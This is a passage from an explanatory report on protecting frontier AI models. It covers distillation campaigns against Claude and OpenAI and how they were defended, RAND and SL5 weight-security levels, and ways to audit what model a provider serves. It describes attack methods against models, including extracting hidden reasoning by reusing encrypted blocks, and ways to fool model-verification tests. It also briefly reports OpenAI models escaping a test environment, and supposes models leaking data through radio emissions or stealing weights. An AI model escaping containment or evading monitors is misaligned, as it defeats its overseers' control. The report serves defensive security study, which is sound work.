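| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
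| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a proxy service through a shell company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' output.

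These totals don't show how much training data the companies obtained. Zhipu, for instance, used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Zhipu and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary AI research.

OpenAI's accusation involved far fewer requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that operators tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, not all of them successful. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group. Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI later found similar activity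 from 15,000 user accounts. Google published a threat report on distillation earlier in the year.

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic began moving to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

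The evidence is fairly detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Attribution is also harder when companies share proxy services. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 supports the accusations and, according to eSecurity Planet, dates DeepSeek's activity to late 2024 or earlier. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may not be fully independent.

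Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and neither did Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

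### What the defences achieve, and whom they inconvenience

Hiding the scores protects against parameter extraction but does little about distillation, which needs only text. Limits on each customer's requests don't help much either, because the operators have so many accounts:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 per account over the whole of the campaigns described in February

16,000 requests ÷ 4,000 users = 4 per user over two days at OpenAI

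A programmer working with Claude could easily send 670 requests in a few weeks, so any request limit strict enough to stop these accounts would drive away honest customers first.

Developers can make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and bans those who don't. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to a second pool. Just Security writes that replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours. Operators also use real companies' stolen access keys, which an intruder might find in a gateway, for example. An identity check on the account's owner won't expose these operators. Identity checks also require honest customers to hand over personal documents.

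Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising than judging each request separately. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest a campaign to copy the model. Operators try to hide the pattern by mixing in unrelated customers' requests, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins.

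Anthropic also screens requests for attempts to extract a model's reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to individual requests, the filter could still block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated extraction attempts expensive, but customers may also pay for legitimate requests that the filter blocks by mistake.

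Providers protect the model's reasoning most heavily. They show customers a summary and keep the full text encrypted. To avoid storing the text, they send it as an encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns the block with the next request. However, a block from one conversation also worked in others. Researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk found that they could give a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and have it write out the contents. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the provider's own system decrypted the block.

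OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged the findings, and the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can now use a block. Anthropic also prevents API accounts created since 31 August from changing the earlier part of a conversation with certain newer models. Some companies had to adapt their software. Customers who want to check how a model reached its answer see only a summary.

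OpenAI reports that automated attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two results, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. At the lower rate, an attacker who could make a million attempts before losing their accounts would still obtain about 2,000 pieces of reasoning.

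Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that distillers now take 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens from Anthropic's platform. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes the final answers, examples of tool use and grades that distillers also want. Some distillers may have moved elsewhere. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards against cyberattacks, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic turned away significant revenue by blocking this traffic.

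An output watermark could give a provider evidence of distillation, but only after a rival had trained its model. The provider makes its own model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical pattern in a large amount of text. A rival's model trained on that text may show the same pattern. The rival could weaken the pattern by rewriting or filtering the answers before training, and making the preference too strong would worsen the text for all users. Anthropic's February and September reports don't cite a watermark as evidence.

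Copying a model from purchased transcripts is harder to stop than copying it through direct requests, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes. The original customer may have asked genuine questions from a genuine account, leaving the provider nothing suspicious to detect.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary learning?

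"Theft" is a loose word for distillation, because the copier takes no file and the developer still has its model. The word fits the stolen credit cards and access keys much better. If the attributions are right, the claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax broke Anthropic's terms of service is more straightforward. It is less clear that the terms bind a company like SenseTime, which allegedly bought its transcripts from someone else.

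Defenders of distillation can reply that American developers also trained their models on other people's work without permission, including pirated books. This comparison is stronger for ordinary answers, which the developers sell to anyone they accept as a customer, than for hidden reasoning, which they never agreed to sell. The South China Morning Post, cited by Tom's Hardware, also claims that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot published for others to use.

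Some Chinese commentators see the accusations as an attempt to hold back competitors. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng compares the accusations to kicking away the ladder. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. A commentary from Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of American technology controls.

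The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The American agencies call it the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI sector. The companies still had to build capable student models, and Anthropic itself says distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

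It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. An American government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks so far, and Anthropic says Zhipu targeted American models' cyber skills before releasing it. The timing suggests distillation helped, but Zhipu also built its own security exercises and training system. Someone would have to retrain GLM-5.3 without the American models' answers to measure their effect, and only Zhipu has the data to do that.

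## Security levels: the controls they require and what developers have adopted

A thief needs only one way to reach the weights, so a company with encrypted memory and strict upload limits can still lose its model if a researcher keeps a second copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND (2024) therefore sets a benchmark for each of its five security levels, listing the measures that RAND, after consulting experts, considers the minimum for stopping the matching class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

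The benchmarks cover training, research, internal use, public deployment and copies run on a customer's premises. RAND offers them as guidance rather than a compliance regime, so two competent security teams could disagree about whether a company has reached SL3.

### What changes from one level to the next

| | Where the weights may be | Staff | Hardware | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Company devices, networks and cloud accounts | Basic security training when they join | Modern devices with built-in protection against malicious code | A cloud provider's guarded data centre |
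| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Encrypted disks; every device on the network is visible | Visitors restricted and logged |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations | A programme to detect insider threats | Bought with security in mind; separate devices for weights | Searched for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on output | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Audited down to the source code; trusted execution environments | No personal devices near the weights; all access logged |
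| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material | Made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; key parts mathematically verified | Everyone supervised; most communication disabled in hardware |

SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary good practice. At these levels, RAND advises companies to use established security products because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws. For SL2, it suggests installing security updates on production systems within 21 days, a deadline too long to protect against the attackers who reached Sysdig's imitation LMDeploy server half a day after an advisory.

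From SL3 upwards, the company has to assume that an attacker already has some access it doesn't know about. It therefore removes as many ways to reach the weights as it can and puts independent layers of security around the rest. At SL4, the company also stops relying on software at the most important points. An upload limit, for example, has to be built into the hardware so that an intruder with administrator rights can't change it.

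RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker had a 20 percent chance of getting through each one:

0.2² = 4 percent for two layers

0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent for four

0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0003 percent for eight

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls four of them, an attacker who steals that account gets through all four.

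The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed completely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The benchmarks for these top two levels are therefore much more speculative than the lower ones.

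### Who may read the weights

The levels differ most clearly in staff access. At SL1, the company gives the groups of employees who need it access to the weights, and records which account opened them and when. It trusts those employees to keep the weights on company equipment.

At SL2, the whole development team may still have access, but only from the company's internal network or through an encrypted connection to it. Employees confirm their identity with a hardware security key, a small device that a remote attacker can't copy, and do so again if more than about a minute has passed since the last check. The system stores its records in a log that nobody can edit. These controls make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little to stop an employee who wants to steal the model. RAND doesn't include insiders among the attackers SL2 must stop, though it calls them one of the biggest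 risks for a company at that level.

The 2024 report is also inconsistent about copies at SL2. Its main text says it is critical to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, but its detailed list allows researchers to make untracked copies on other servers if these follow the same rules and the company regularly searches for any that don't. The main text is the safer guide because a company can't easily protect a copy it hasn't found.

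At SL3, employees have no direct access to the weights file. They work through a software interface that offers only simple operations, such as running the model on an input, and is designed to make copying the weights difficult. Several people must approve any sensitive operation, and both staff and software monitor these operations. At SL4, specialised hardware controls every external connection to the weights. At SL5, nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and even people with permission can't carry large amounts of data out of the room.

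How many people should have access at all? Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent for 500 people

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent for 20 people

The 0.1 percent figure is again only an illustration. A good interface matters as much as the number, because a bribed employee who can only send prompts can leak far less than one who can copy the weights file.

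*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of vetting at the top security level. It sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to "custodian" of the weights. Under the standard, everyone completes a background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company interviews people who know the candidates for the two highest levels. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

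Higher security levels also place more restrictions on employees' private lives. From the third level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Any operation on the weights requires two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a secret between them so that neither half works alone.

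Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state. The company can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain. The two-person rule helps because a planted employee can't act alone, but a state that can plant one employee may be able to plant a second.

### SL3 becomes a checklist

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, expanded the third security level into a standard of 262 controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and protect against organised criminals and insiders.

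The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for instance, requires two people to approve certain commands, but each organisation decides which ones. An adaptation for model weights, called an overlay, can specify copying a checkpoint as one of them.

Detailed controls make SL3 easier to check. For that level, the 2024 benchmark added about 40 measures to those of the lower levels but described many only in general terms, so a company could claim to have an "insider threat program" after assigning the task to one person. However, a list of 262 controls could also encourage a company to complete it without asking whether a thief could get around them.

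RAND designed the standard so that companies could introduce it in stages over 6 to 12 months. A developer that began on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. The December 2026 report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so either company could have been partway through this work. But the 6 to 12 months are a design goal, and a company whose researchers are used to making their own copies of models may need longer.

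### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its technical branch has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it.

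The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, mainly buildings, chips and staff, and organises them into ten families of controls from the same NIST catalogue. Many other controls would be necessary.

Everything at SL5 runs on a network with no connection to the outside world. More strictly isolated areas of this network, called "weight enclaves", hold the protected models. Only software that the company has tested and signed can run in the enclaves, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers, or AI models acting as researchers, can run less thoroughly checked experiments elsewhere on the network.

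Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. To save capacity, the enclave can delete a model's hidden reasoning and send out only the answer. Two enclaves in different buildings can't be connected directly, so anything above the limit has to travel on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day.

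A strict upload limit is more practical here than for a public chatbot, because an enclave doesn't serve millions of customers.

SL5 facilities follow parts of ICD 705, the American standard for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling fully enclose the space, with windows only where safety rules require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

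Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. The draft therefore requires machines in weight enclaves to be kept in shielded racks that reduce these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding also guards against an advanced model itself, which could conceivably send messages by varying its machine's emissions.

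The draft lists misaligned or compromised models among those that might steal model weights, but it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at them. Such theft is now a plausible threat, since OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026.

An SL5 accelerator has to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine or attacks the chip physically. Current products do not meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the processor to separate memory and check code, while the standard requires the accelerator to control both itself. Manufacturers also do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

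Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might combine permitted operations. One approved program might move part of the weights into a temporary area, and another might send out whatever is in that area, so together they leak the model even though each works correctly. Companies could allow only programs they have verified in combination, though this would complicate the software. Better chips would take years, and customers have to request changes before the manufacturer finishes the design.

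The draft also requires companies to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it for material designed to mislead or sabotage their models. According to the draft, nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

### A data centre for answering questions

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models for users such as hospitals and emergency services. A model that never leaves an isolated network can't answer requests from these users.

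The design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes. A data diode has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so information physically can't flow backwards. A service that receives questions and returns answers therefore needs at least one diode in each direction. Only the outgoing diode could carry weights out, so the facility still needs strict control over what passes through it.

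RAND also wants formally verified protocols for communication between the parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design behaves as specified for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. This could rule out classes of mistakes, such as the unsafe message formats in SGLang. But the proof covers only what the specification includes, so if it omits timing, a verified system could still reveal prompts through the speed of its replies.

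The facility has limited connectivity, admits few people and runs software that does not change. Keeping the software unchanged would block a poisoned update like LiteLLM's, but it would presumably also make new models and repairs slower to install. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions limit its general use.

RAND's 2024 report said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", while the 2026 report says an SL5 centre can be built today with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned internet-connected systems made from standard products, and the design in the 2026 report removes most of what makes those systems hard to defend.

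Neither the SL5 Task Force nor RAND describes a completed facility. The Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029, and RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. The claim that such a facility "can be built today" is therefore about the available components, and nobody has yet tested it by attacking a finished facility.

### What ordinary data-centre standards omit

Most companies protect their data centres according to general standards. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined how well the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's catalogue, fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found six gaps.

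| Area | What the standards miss |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving, but most training traffic stays among the accelerators, where there is often no place to inspect it |
| Management systems | An intruder in the systems that start, update and repair machines can spread through a whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Accelerators and network cards add many components to trust, and a few suppliers give buyers little bargaining power |
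| Checkpoints | Each saved checkpoint is both a backup and a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Monitoring may be too slow for the amount of traffic, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical emissions | They rarely require shielding outside classified buildings |

According to FAI, a think tank, the standards work for the systems they were written for, and much of their content also applies to AI. But a company could pass an ordinary audit while leaving its checkpoints in storage that too many people can read. For now, FAI recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's catalogue, isolating management networks and treating checkpoint storage as one of the most sensitive systems. RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft both build on that catalogue.

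NIST's draft guide, SP 800-239, was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. They find that the outward-facing part of an AI data centre handles much more than a supercomputer's does. The data centre's storage system may also fetch outside documents while a model is answering and share models with other organisations. The part that holds the weights can therefore have its own outside connections, which a guard on the public interface doesn't cover.

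The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, site perimeter, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. These omissions matter for weight security because a technician or supplier can get past even a perfectly configured network. The SL5 draft is most detailed on several of these subjects, so the two documents complement each other.

Individual companies may also be unable to check their suppliers, because a single customer can't ask the questions about distant subcontractors that a government can. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components.

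### What developers say and what others have confirmed

RAND's 2024 report observed that AI companies had promised to increase security as their models became more dangerous, but that their policies did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so. The five levels were meant to help companies develop those plans.

Security staff from several companies have since helped to define SL5, the highest level. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, but says that this doesn't imply endorsement. Their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

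Anthropic has described its own measures in more detail. In May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data as part of its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's own policy and isn't necessarily equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. The limits resemble a measure that RAND introduces only at SL4, where it wants them enforced by hardware. But having one such control doesn't qualify a company for SL4, which also requires all the controls from the lower levels. The limits are self-reported, and outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's account how low they are or how many systems they cover.

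Some evidence suggests that developers haven't always met even the lower levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SL2 forbids this. The talk is undated and doesn't name the companies, so the practice may have ended at the leading developers.

There is less outside confirmation. The December report on OpenAI and Anthropic relies on unnamed sources. The Hacktron test at OpenAI gave evidence of a weakness, but it didn't show how well the company protects its weights, which should be behind further layers of security.

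RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a company to hire an elite outside team, pay it well, show it the system's design and code, and let it act as a dishonest employee. Publishing how far such a team got would give outsiders much better evidence than a count of controls.

### Can a model be both secure and useful?

A model that serves the public can't meet the SL5 draft, which allows no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less over time. They think a developer whose models are close to automating AI research would earn more by using them to improve their successors than by serving customers. That developer could keep its best model on the isolated network and sell a weaker one.

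A developer that relies on customers to pay for its next data centre would lose revenue to any competitor willing to sell its best model if it withheld its own. SL5 is therefore realistic mainly for internal models and the specialised services that RAND describes, though this is a prediction about business and may be wrong. The reasonable goal for a public chatbot is a lower level, accepting that a determined state could probably steal the model.

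Strict security also slows research. The measures that experts expected to harm productivity and company culture were among the most disputed in RAND's 2024 report. The usual reply is that few researchers need to read the weights, and those who only run the model can use an interface. The SL5 draft partly follows this approach by allowing freer experiments outside the enclaves.

This reply works less well for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The draft lists it among the activities that need direct access to the weights, so it would have to take place inside an enclave, where researchers can't try out code interactively. These researchers are the most likely to notice a hidden goal or backdoor. A developer that adopted the draft would need to give them good approved tools, because otherwise the controls that protect the model from theft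 would also make it harder to understand.

### Is the file the right thing to protect?

A competitor may not need the weights if it learns how the developer made them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who obtained two years' worth of such methods could therefore match a model with

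1 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1/8

of the computing power they would otherwise need.

Ideas are also much harder to guard. They are in source code, chat messages and employees' memories, and a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists, who thought that even weak attackers could do well by exploiting people's carelessness, for example at conferences.

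The report proposes five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. The central measure is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know the whole of an important method. The first two levels are mostly good habits, and the third adds formal classification of secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two to involve isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They think protecting insights would conflict with productivity more than protecting weights would, because research depends on people sharing what they have learned.

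This is a good argument against spending everything on protecting the weights, but a poor one for leaving them unprotected. Someone who steals an idea still needs data, skilled staff and a lot of computing power to train a model. A criminal group has none of these, but could rent enough machines to run a stolen model. Protecting weights therefore helps most against attackers who couldn't build a frontier model themselves. For a state with its own large AI companies, the ideas may be worth nearly as much as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat weight security as a precondition for protecting ideas, partly because weights can reveal how a developer made them. They accept that a company may choose different security levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its ideas.

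A similar objection is that if open models trail the best closed models by only a few months, a stolen model will soon be worth little. But a short lag also makes the defender's task easier, because the defence only has to delay a thief until open models catch up. By then the developer will have a newer model, which the same controls can also protect.

How much a developer should spend on protection therefore depends on how long its lead over open models lasts. SL3 takes perhaps a year to introduce and is useful for every later model. A shielded SL5 building takes longer and makes sense only for a developer that expects its closed models to stay well ahead, or to become dangerous before open models of the same ability appear. A lead of a few months could also be worth much more than it is now if AI systems were doing most of the research.

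### Who watches the custodians?

Protecting a powerful model from outsiders also concentrates control of it among fewer people. At SL5, a small vetted group would control systems that most of their colleagues could never examine. If executives used the model to gain unfair influence over a market or an election, fewer employees could notice and object. The SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities. Government help with vetting would involve an outside party, but it could also give officials a say in who works on the most capable models.

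Weak security doesn't solve this problem, because a stolen model would give the same power to a foreign government or a criminal group, which would answer to nobody in the developer's country. Some of the controls can also restrain the company's leaders. For example, if the two-person rule has no exceptions for senior staff, it would stop a chief executive from secretly copying or altering a model.

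The rule works only if the second person can safely refuse. An employee who expects to lose their job for refusing will probably approve the request. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires the company to give its security team the power to resist pressure from other parts of the organisation. This is one of the cheapest measures on the list, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that it works before someone senior has asked for an exception.

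## Auditing a deployed model and the security around it

A developer may claim that it guards its weights well, that customers get the model they pay for, and that this model behaves safely. These claims need different evidence. To check the first, an auditor has to inspect the company's machines, logs and working habits. To check the second, the auditor needs evidence that links a particular reply to a particular set of weights. To check the third, the auditor tests the model, and the results are useful to customers only if the service still runs the same model.

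Whether a deployed model is the one its provider claims to serve is largely independent of whether its weights are secure. A well-guarded data centre can serve a compressed version of the model, and a thief may already have copied a model that passes every identity check.

### Certificates, test break-ins and weight-security assessments

Business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks controls that the company itself has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies how a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them and reviews the results. In both cases the company chooses which systems are audited, so an audit of a chatbot may not cover the research cluster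 that stores its checkpoints.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose 1 percent of a company's 2,000 access permissions are wrong and the auditor examines 25. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22 percent

A sample of this size can expose a badly run company, but a thief needs only one of the 20 faulty permissions.

In a penetration test, hired attackers look for a way in. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't prove the system is secure, because a different team, more time or looser rules might have led to one. Compliance audits and penetration tests can therefore give very different impressions of the same company. OpenAI advertises both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, yet Hacktron's researchers still reached its private code.

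Assessors using a weight-security standard check things that other assessments may skip, such as where every copy of the weights is and which interfaces could output them. Since August 2026, they have had a detailed list to work from in RAND's SL3 standard.

| Check | What the auditor examines | What it can miss | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A sample of the controls the company describes | Systems out of scope; controls the company never promised | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
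| ISO 27001 | How the company manages security risks | Whether a skilled thief could get past the controls | The certificate is public, the auditor's findings are not |
| Penetration test | Routes that one team tries in a limited time | Everything else, often including bribery and physical access | The company, and some customers in summary |
| SL3 assessment | Controls on the weights and everything that can reach them | Attacks by capable states, which SL3 isn't meant to stop | Whoever the company chooses |

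OpenAI and Anthropic tell customers which certificates they hold, but neither has published an independent assessment against RAND's security levels. The second-hand press report of December 2026 is the closest substitute.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks by skilled teams) second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells auditing and red-teaming. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for signs of bias.

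### Why a provider might serve a different model

A provider can save a great deal of money by compressing a model. The server described earlier had 1,128 GB of accelerator memory and used 1,000 GB of it for a trillion weights at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, the weights take up 500 GB:

1,128 GB − 500 GB = 628 GB for conversations, instead of 128 GB

The same machine can therefore hold almost five times as many conversations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save computing resources: sending requests to a smaller model when the service is busy, skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting reasoning short, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

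The temptation is probably greatest for companies that resell access to other people's models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it. They often behaved differently from the official services, and there was evidence that some endpoints served a different model from the one advertised. Four of the 17 shadow providers identified in the paper had closed by the time of writing.

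Auditors have reason to check which version of a model even a reputable developer is running, because a safety evaluation applies to one version and the developer may have changed the model since. FAR.AI's account of its *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would also help a developer notice that an insider or intruder had replaced its model.

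### Comparing the answers

The simplest test an outsider can run is to give the service a standard benchmark and compare the score with the published one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that this test is poor at detecting quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Quantized models scored nearly the same as the originals, and the differences were too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

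Comparing distributions of answers is more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled about ten replies per prompt from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. The median detection rate was 77 percent across the alterations they tried. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of these differences may not have involved any intent to deceive, since a different serving framework or a bug can also change a model's answers.

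A provider can make detection much harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some of the replies. Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a certain prompt 50 percent of the time and the cheaper one 60 percent. An auditor needs about 190 queries to detect the difference 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If only a fifth of the replies come from the cheaper model, the overall rate of "yes" answers is 52 percent. The difference is then five times smaller, so the auditor needs roughly 5² = 25 times as many queries, or about 4,900. According to Song, model equality testing fails when a provider substitutes 20 percent of its replies or fewer.

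The provider may also recognise the test. Sending the same odd prompt ten times looks suspicious, and the provider can route such requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that avoids this. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt to the service once and has a trusted copy of the model answer it, say, 99 times. The auditor then scores all 100 replies and records the rank of the service's reply. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, the models probably differ.

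These tests need a trusted source of reference answers. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run a copy. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the auditor can use the developer's official service. For the official service itself, people outside the company have only records of its earlier answers.

### Fingerprints of the computation

If the provider cooperates, it can send evidence from inside the model along with each reply. TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, uses the hidden vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. For 32 tokens from a model with a width of 4,096, these vectors take up

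32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

TOPLOC stores only the model's largest activation values and their positions, in 258 bytes. A verifier runs the same model over the prompt and reply in one prefill pass and checks that the values match, allowing for small rounding differences. The TOPLOC paper reports that the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision tested.

Activation-DiFR, a related method from *DiFR*, combines the values at random into an even shorter fingerprint. It can detect 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens.

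A dishonest provider can still pass such checks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the real model processed the text, so another model could have written it. The provider could generate a reply with a small model, run the real model over the finished text and send the real fingerprint. This would still save money, because prefill is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating text token by token. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the real one, the fraud costs between

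1/10 + 1/10 = 20 percent and 1/10 + 1/3 ≈ 43 percent

of honest service. Replaying the model's random choices, the method used against hidden weights in replies, closes most of this gap because it also checks how the model picked each word. For 4-bit compression, it reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

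The verifier needs the weights and the whole conversation, including any hidden system prompt. That is no obstacle for open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust an auditor with a copy of the weights.

### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

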